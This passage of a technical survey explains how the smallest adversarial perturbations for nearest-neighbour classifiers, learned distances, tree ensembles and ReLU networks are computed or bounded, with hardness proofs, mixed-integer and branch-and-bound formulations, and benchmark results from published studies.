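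The learned distance can greatly change the size of the smallest perturbation. In the earlier case, the input was (0, 0), with a same-label example at (0, 1) and a different-label example at (3, 0), and the minimum under Euclidean distance was 1.265. If M gives the second feature four times the weight of the first, the inequality becomes 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ ≥ 2.5. Its shortest solution is (0.3, −0.4), so the minimum falls to 0.5, even though (0, 1) is still the nearest example to the original input.

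Real metric-learning methods have the same problem. The next table gives the exact percentage of MNIST test digits that 1-NN misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify by a perturbation within the given ℓ2 radius.

| Distance | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3 | 11.2 | 27.4 |
| Neighbourhood components analysis | 2.5 | 14.0 | 45.2 |
| Large margin nearest neighbour | 3.2 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
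| Adversarially robust metric learning | 2.4 | 8.9 | 22.2 |

The second and third methods learn distances for accuracy alone. The large-margin distance is slightly more accurate than the Euclidean one on unperturbed digits but far less robust. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* introduces the last method, which chooses M to make the lower bound on the minimum perturbation large for the training examples. The bound is an explicit formula in M, so training can use its gradient, whereas the exact minimum has to be computed by a solver. The resulting distance had the lowest error at all three radii.

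### Neighbours among a network's features

Another way to learn a distance is to pass every input through a neural network and compare the network's internal features, a list of numbers φ(x), instead of the inputs themselves. The perturbed input is at least as near to xⱼ as to xᵢ when

φ(z + δ) · (φ(xⱼ) − φ(xᵢ)) ≥ ½ (‖φ(xⱼ)‖² − ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²).

This condition is linear in the features φ(z + δ), but the attacker controls δ. If φ is a linear map, the condition is also linear in δ, and the distance is a Mahalanobis distance. If φ is a ReLU network, the condition is linear in δ only while no unit switches on or off. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* gives this as the reason the exact method for ordinary 1-NN does not transfer, since linear constraints on the input cannot enforce the required constraints on the features.

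One could solve the quadratic programmes separately for every on/off pattern, but there may again be exponentially many patterns. Finding the nearest point in feature space does not avoid this, because there may be no input that produces those features, and the input that comes closest to producing them may be far from z.

The loss of linearity alone does not prove that the problem is hard, since a cleverer algorithm might exist. But NP-hardness follows quickly from the penalty g that encoded 3-SAT in a ReLU network. On the cube of inputs between 0 and 1, g reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and is at least 1 everywhere if it is not. Add an extra input t and let the network compute a single feature,

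φ(x, t) = g(x) − ReLU(t − 1).

The input z has t = 0 and every coordinate of x equal to ½. Its feature value c is the value of g at the centre of the cube. The two stored examples are z, labelled A, and the same point with t = 2c, labelled B, whose feature value is 1 − c. The values c and 1 − c are equally far from ½, so 1-NN assigns the label B where φ is below ½. Within an ℓ∞ distance of ½ from z, the extra term is 0 and x stays in the cube, so the label B occurs there exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem is therefore NP-hard even with two stored examples, one feature and one hidden layer.

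As with the earlier reductions, this does not prove that the features of a network trained on images are hard to handle. They are likely to be about as hard to verify as the network itself, but this is an inference from the on/off patterns the two share. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* covers only linear distances and leaves robustness verification for nonlinear ones to future work.

Lower bounds are still possible if a perturbation of size r moves the network's features by at most L·r. For example, if the lower bound for ordinary k-NN in feature space is 3 and L is 10, no input perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the label. A larger L than necessary still gives a correct, though weaker, bound.

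## What exact solvers achieve on real models

The hardness theorems concern the worst case in each class of models. So far, only experiments have shown how long an exact solver takes on a model trained to recognise digits.

### Trees as a mixed-integer programme

For tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold test in the ensemble gets a variable p, which is 1 if the perturbed input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Logically equivalent tests share a variable. Each leaf gets a variable l, which is 1 if the perturbed input reaches that leaf. The programme grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

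Their worked example has one tree and the input (0, 3). The root tests whether x₀ < 2. Inputs that pass go to a second test, x₀ < 1, and end in a leaf with the value −2 if they pass it and 1 if they fail. Inputs that fail at the root go to the test x₁ < 1 and end in a leaf with the value −1 or 2. The variables for the three tests are p₀, p₁ and p₂, in that order, and the leaf variables are l₁ to l₄. The input (0, 3) reaches the first leaf, so its label is negative.

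The programme needs three kinds of constraint. Tests on the same feature must be consistent, so p₁ ≤ p₀, because a number below 1 is also below 2. The leaves must agree with the tests:

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1, l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄), l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂, l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄.

The label must also change, so −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0. With many trees, this sum runs over all their leaves.

The test variables also determine the distance. A feature that leaves its current interval moves only to the nearest point of the new one, so each feature can change by only finitely many amounts. For the squared ℓ2 norm, the objective in the example is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. It is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if x₀ rises to 1, and 4 if x₀ rises to 2, and it increases by 4 if x₁ falls below 1. For ℓ0, the objective is 1 − p₁ + p₂. For ℓ∞, the programme minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as every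 feature's change.

Without the whole-number requirement, this would be an ordinary linear programme, and the answer would be too small. In the example, setting l₁ = ⅓ and l₂ = ⅔ brings the tree's output to 0 with an objective value of ⅔, as if the input were partly in one leaf and partly in another. No real input can do this, but the relaxed minimum is still a lower bound. The solver then tries both whole values of p₁. The label cannot change if p₁ = 1, so the solution comes from p₁ = 0, where the minimum is 1 and every variable is a whole number. The smallest perturbation therefore raises x₀ from 0 to 1.

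This method of relaxing the problem, bounding it and splitting it on one variable is called branch and bound. Its running time depends mainly on how many splits it needs, and two choices in the translation help keep that number low. Once every p is 0 or 1, the constraints force exactly one leaf variable per tree to be 1, so Kantchelian and colleagues declare the leaf variables continuous and the solver never splits on them. They also avoid "big-M" constants, large numbers that switch a constraint on or off and often make the relaxation looser.

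### A thousand trees in 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the programme on telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, using 100 test images that all their models classified correctly. The commercial solver Gurobi found the exact minimum perturbation under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 deep. A thousand trees with up to 16 leaves each have as many as 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, so the solver must have ruled out nearly all of them without checking each one.

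Both ensembles were very accurate, with error rates of 0.25 and 0.20 per cent, but under every norm the smallest perturbations found for them were smaller than those found for any other model in the comparison. The comparison is reliable for two linear classifiers and a classifier built from 60 linear ones, because the solver found their exact minima too. For a neural network and a support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used only attacks. The true minima for these two models could be smaller than reported, so the experiment does not prove that they were more robust than the tree ensembles.

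Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a hardened ensemble. In each round of boosting, they used a fast attack to change up to 28 pixels of every training image, then trained the next tree on the altered images as well as the originals. Over 1,000 rounds, they used more than 11 million altered images. The hardened ensemble had the same number of trees as before, now of depth 6, and a slightly lower error rate of 0.20 per cent. On this model the exact solver was still branching after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best perturbation it had found after an hour instead of exact values.

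These upper bounds can show that the hardened ensemble is less robust than another model, but not that it is more robust. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the perturbations found for it were much smaller than the exact minima of the original ensemble, so hardening against changes to a few pixels had made the ensemble more fragile under these norms. Under ℓ0, the hardened ensemble seemed to be the most robust model of all, but a longer search might have found smaller perturbations.

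The experiment also shows that a model's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The hardened trees were deeper, with up to 64 leaves instead of 16, which accounts for some of the extra time. But training had also removed many of the small perturbations. A solver can discard any search branch whose lower bound exceeds the smallest perturbation found so far, so it can discard far fewer branches when even the smallest perturbation is large.

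### Many inputs, one ensemble

Measuring a model's robustness means solving the problem for thousands of inputs, and the usual methods solve each one from scratch. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that the solutions resemble each other. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two ensembles, one trained on MNIST and the other on a collection of spam web pages. In both cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the features changed in more than 5 per cent of the examples.

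Their method first solves a few inputs in full and counts how often each feature changes. For later inputs, it lets only the most frequently changed features vary. Fixing the others determines the outcome of many tests in the trees, so the method can remove every branch that the input can no longer reach. For example, if a tree tests whether a person's age is below 50 and the age is fixed at 55, the method removes the branch for younger people. The smaller ensemble then goes to an existing solver, either the MILP or Veritas, a heuristic search through the graph of overlapping leaves.

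Cascioli and colleagues choose the number of features by starting with the top 5 per cent and testing statistically whether this restriction misses too many adversarial examples. If it might, they test 10, 20 and then 30 per cent, and use 40 per cent without a test if all of these fail.

Any adversarial example for the pruned ensemble also works on the full one, because the two give the same output whenever the fixed features keep their values. A failed search of the pruned ensemble doesn't prove that the full one has no adversarial example, since finding one might require changing a fixed feature. The safe version of the method therefore gives the pruned search a short time limit and runs the full search if the pruned one fails. Across the experiments, the new methods were on average 7.7 times as fast as the originals, and at most 35 times.

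That speed-up helps an attacker more than a verifier. If an input is robust within the chosen ℓ∞ radius, the pruned search finds nothing and the full search still has to run, so the first attempt only adds time. The method also answers only the decision version of the problem. The pruned search may return a perturbation that is within the radius but larger than the minimum, because the smallest one may change a feature that the search holds fixed.

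### Splitting on the state of a unit

Branch and bound also works for ReLU networks, where the solver branches on whether a unit is on or off instead of on a threshold test. The solver first computes the range of each unit's weighted sum s over the permitted inputs. A unit whose sum cannot change sign is already linear. For any other unit, the solver replaces the graph of max(0, s) over that range with the smallest triangle that contains it. If s can range from −1 to 1, for example, the output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y ≤ (s + 1)/2. Linear inequalities alone describe the relaxed network, so linear programming can find the current label's smallest possible lead in it.

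If that lead is positive, no permitted perturbation changes the label. If it is not, the solver runs the real network on the input that the relaxation proposes. If the label changes, that input is an adversarial example. Otherwise, the solver picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two smaller ones, one with the unit on and one with it off.

The four-clause network from the 3-SAT construction is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its label changes where g falls below ½. Its formula is unsatisfiable, so a verifier should be able to prove that g never falls below ½. In the relaxed network, the penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1) can be as low as 0 for a fractional input. The clause terms are also 0 at (½, ½), so the relaxed minimum is 0 and the first attempt at a proof fails. The real network gives g = 4 at (½, ½), so that point is not an adversarial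 example either.

The solver now splits on the unit ReLU(2x₁ − 1). If the unit is on, x₁ is at least ½ and the penalty on x₁ is exactly 1 − x₁. This penalty has weight 4, which raises the relaxed minimum to 1, at x₁ = 1. By symmetry, the minimum is also 1 if the unit is off. Both values are above ½, so one split completes the proof, although the six units undecided at the start have 64 on/off patterns. For the satisfiable formula with three clauses, the same split moves the relaxed minimum to (1, 1), where the real network gives g = 0, so the solver has found an adversarial example.

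Solving a linear programme for every branch is slow in a large network. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the most effective current tools combine branch and bound with tunable linear bounds. For an undecided unit, y ≥ αs holds for every α between 0 and 1. A tool can pass such bounds from layer to layer with simple arithmetic, then adjust the values of α to tighten the final bound as much as possible. The bounds for a single branch are often weaker than those from a full linear programme, but if they are much faster to compute, the tool can examine many more branches in the same time.

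### Large networks and small hard ones

In 2017, Katz and colleagues worked on collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that properties such as adversarial robustness can now be verified for networks with more than a million neurons, but that networks with more than a few million remain a challenge. Developers have compared their tools since 2020 at VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verification. Soltanalian cites the report on the 2025 competition as showing that the algorithms are still improving, but also that difficulty varies widely between benchmarks.

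Neuron count is a poor measure of what a solver can handle, because the solver has to split only on units that could be either active or inactive within the chosen radius. Comparing two results therefore requires the radius, the time limit and the share of inputs the solver decided, as well as the network's size.

The 96 networks that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* builds from logical formulas are tiny by comparison. The smallest has 5 inputs and 15 hidden units, and the largest has 144 inputs and 1,152 hidden units, all in one layer. But each input can take any value from 0 to 1, so a solver can't rely on a small radius to fix which units are active before the search.

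Some of these networks are easier than the theorem might suggest. For the unsatisfiable half, the construction starts with the contradiction x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ and repeatedly splits a clause in two on a new variable. A solver that branches on the same variables in the same order reaches a contradiction in every branch, with exactly one final branch per clause. For the largest formula, that is 864 final branches, compared with 2¹⁴⁴ assignments. This order is easy to find because x₁ appears in every clause, and after each split some variable again appears in every remaining clause. A general-purpose solver may still branch in a much worse order. Guaranteeing that every branch-and-bound solver takes exponential time would require formulas without short proofs of unsatisfiability.

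The paper translated these networks and several hundred other problems into C programs. It tested them with eight general software verifiers, which look for errors in ordinary code, rather than with VNN-COMP tools. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem. Averaged over all 912 problems, the eight tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases, a wrong one in 3 per cent and no usable verdict in 86 per cent, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The formula networks make up only about a tenth of the benchmark, so these averages are weak evidence of how the tools performed on them. More broadly, the paper found that the tools could not reliably check more than one neural layer at a time.

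Software verifiers face a harder task than the tools at VNN-COMP because they follow the rounding of every arithmetic operation. The competition's tools treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer evaluates it in 32-bit or shorter arithmetic, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* cites evidence that these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs. Counterexamples were more reliable. The paper ran the tools' counterexamples for 208 problems from the 2022 competition on the C versions of the networks, and reproduced a violation for all but two of the problems. An adversarial example is easy to test on the deployed program, but a proof about real numbers needs a safety margin before it applies to that program.

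### Fewer than three programmes per input

The exact method for 1-NN runs in polynomial time, but it is practical only with a fast solver for its quadratic programmes. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds for one programme when they stored 6,000 examples, a tenth of MNIST. Each input needs one programme for every stored example with a different label, about 5,400 in this case, so the commercial solver would take some 30 hours per input. Their own method solves all the programmes for an input in 3 seconds.

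Most of the gain comes from skipping programmes. The method goes through the examples with a different label from nearest to farthest, and skips any x_j if the input's distance to a bisector separating the two exceeds the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. Wang and colleagues check only eight such bisectors for each x_j, which takes little computation and is almost always enough.

On the full MNIST training set, this left an average of 2.53 of about 54,000 programmes to solve per input. Without sorting, it left 25.49, because the solver took longer to find a perturbation small enough to rule out the rest. Sorting cut the average time from 36.7 to 8.3 seconds when the method handled one input at a time.

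A second test removes inequalities from the remaining programmes. The solver can ignore the inequality for an example x_i with the original label if the input is already nearer to x_j than to x_i and the bisector between x_j and x_i is too far away for the perturbation to reach, because the inequality will then still hold after the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues solve each programme by greedy coordinate ascent on its dual. The dual has a non-negative weight λᵢ for every inequality aᵢ · δ ≥ cᵢ, and the perturbation is δ = Σ λᵢaᵢ. All weights start at 0. Each step picks the weight that most needs correcting, typically that of the most violated inequality, and changes only that weight until its inequality holds with equality or the weight reaches 0.

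In the earlier example with three stored points, the inequalities are 3δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 4 and 3δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 4, and the minimum is at (4/3, 0).

| Step | Weight changed | λ₁ | λ₂ | δ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | first | 0.4 | 0 | (1.2, −0.4) | 1.265 |
| 2 | second | 0.4 | 0.08 | (1.44, −0.32) | 1.290 |
| 3 | first | 0.336 | 0.08 | (1.248, −0.256) | 1.306 |

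Each step overshoots a little on the other inequality, and the next step corrects it. The error in the weights shrinks by a fifth each time, and both weights approach 2/9. The weights give a valid lower bound whenever the solver stops.

Greedy coordinate ascent suits 1-NN because it can leave most of the weights at 0 throughout, whereas a standard solver works on all of them at once. In a test on a tenth of the MNIST training data, it was more than 60 times as fast as three standard packages, with every solver using the same sorting and skipping.

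The next table compares the exact method with attacks and the bisector bound on 100 correctly classified MNIST digits, using all 60,000 stored examples.

| Method | Mean ℓ2 size | Time for 100 digits (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Bisector lower bound | 1.370 | 102 |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 178 |
| Exact method, ten nearest candidates only | 1.491 | 108 |
| Exact method, nearest candidate only | 1.530 | 44 |
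| Gradient attack on a smoothed classifier | 1.616 | 164 |
| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 | 512 |
| Straight line, one attempt | 1.851 | 145 |

Once the exact method has checked the ten nearest candidates, the average agrees with the true minimum to three decimals. It uses the remaining 70 seconds to prove that none of the other candidates is closer. It is also faster than the best-of-ten straight-line attack, whose perturbations are 18 per cent larger than necessary. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, the exact minimum averaged 1.128 and the 100 inputs took 131 seconds.

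### 1-NN against a neural network

Wang and colleagues also compared 1-NN to a ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1, an ℓ∞ perturbation. The table gives percentages of test images.

| Dataset | Model | Wrong without perturbation | Wrong under attack | Not proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
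| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41 | 27.06 | 27.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.36 | 81.85 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47 | 78.25 | 78.25 |

For 1-NN, the last two columns match because the method is exact. For the network they differ, and the 100 per cent is only an upper bound on the share of images that have an adversarial perturbation. It comes from an incomplete verifier by Wong and Kolter, which relaxes the network to a convex problem without branching. On MNIST the verifier failed to prove any image safe, and the attack fooled the network on 81.68 per cent of images. The true share is between these two figures, and a complete solver might have narrowed the range.

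The comparison does not depend on the verifier, however. The attack alone proves that the network fails on at least 81.68 per cent of the MNIST images, about three times the exact figure of 27.06 per cent for 1-NN. A loose verifier could account for only about 18 of the 73 percentage points between 27.06 and 100. On Fashion-MNIST the difference between 78.25 and 81.85 is small, and 1-NN has more than twice the network's error rate on unperturbed images.

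The choice of network matters more. Wang and colleagues mention no special training for robustness, although they note that developers can build bounds like Wong and Kolter's into training to make networks easier to verify. Their table therefore appears to compare 1-NN with an undefended network, and a robustly trained one could do much better in all three columns. They do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they add that its ordinary error rate is high on more complex datasets such as CIFAR and ImageNet. Exact robustness results for 1-NN are of limited use on such datasets.

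### Solvers for binary inputs

Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation for 1-NN is NP-hard when inputs must stay binary, so Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers for that case. They tried two approaches on an ordinary laptop. The first is an integer quadratic programme, which they ran in Gurobi. It has a 0/1 variable for each feature of the perturbed input, plus two variables for the distances to the nearest positive and the nearest negative example, and it requires the negative example to be closer.

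The second approach translates the question into logic for a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments. Suppose the input is positive. Each negative example has a variable that, if true, forces the perturbed input to be nearer to that example than to any positive one, and at least one of these variables must be true. Features on which two stored examples agree do not affect which is nearer, so the solver can compare distances by counting matches on the features where they differ. If a positive and a negative example differ in 13 pixels, the perturbed input is nearer to the negative one exactly when it matches that example in at least 7 of the 13. Another constraint limits the number of flipped features, and running the solver repeatedly with different limits finds the minimum.

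This requires one counting constraint for each pair of a positive and a negative example, so 500 examples of each kind give 250,000 constraints. Barceló and colleagues used a recent solver that handles such constraints without first breaking them into many small clauses.

They timed both approaches on random binary vectors with random labels, repeating each measurement 30 times. The integer programme scaled much better, but the comparison was uneven because Gurobi solved it on eight threads, while the SAT solver used one. They conclude that exact answers are practical for hundreds of features and up to about a thousand stored examples. In their introduction they are more optimistic, and mention handling thousands of examples in under two minutes.

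A thousand examples is far fewer than the 60,000 that Wang and colleagues handled, but hardness is only part of the reason. Barceló and colleagues also tested the polynomial-time method for Euclidean distance on subsets of MNIST, and they report the same practical range for their experiments as a whole. They solved the convex programmes with a standard library from Python and left pruning to future work. Pruning like that of Wang and colleagues would also work for binary inputs. For each candidate x_j, every rival requires some minimum number of flips, and the largest of these numbers is a lower bound on the flips needed for that candidate, which can be computed without search. A solver could skip every candidate whose bound is no smaller than the best solution so far, but each remaining candidate would still require solving an NP-hard covering problem.
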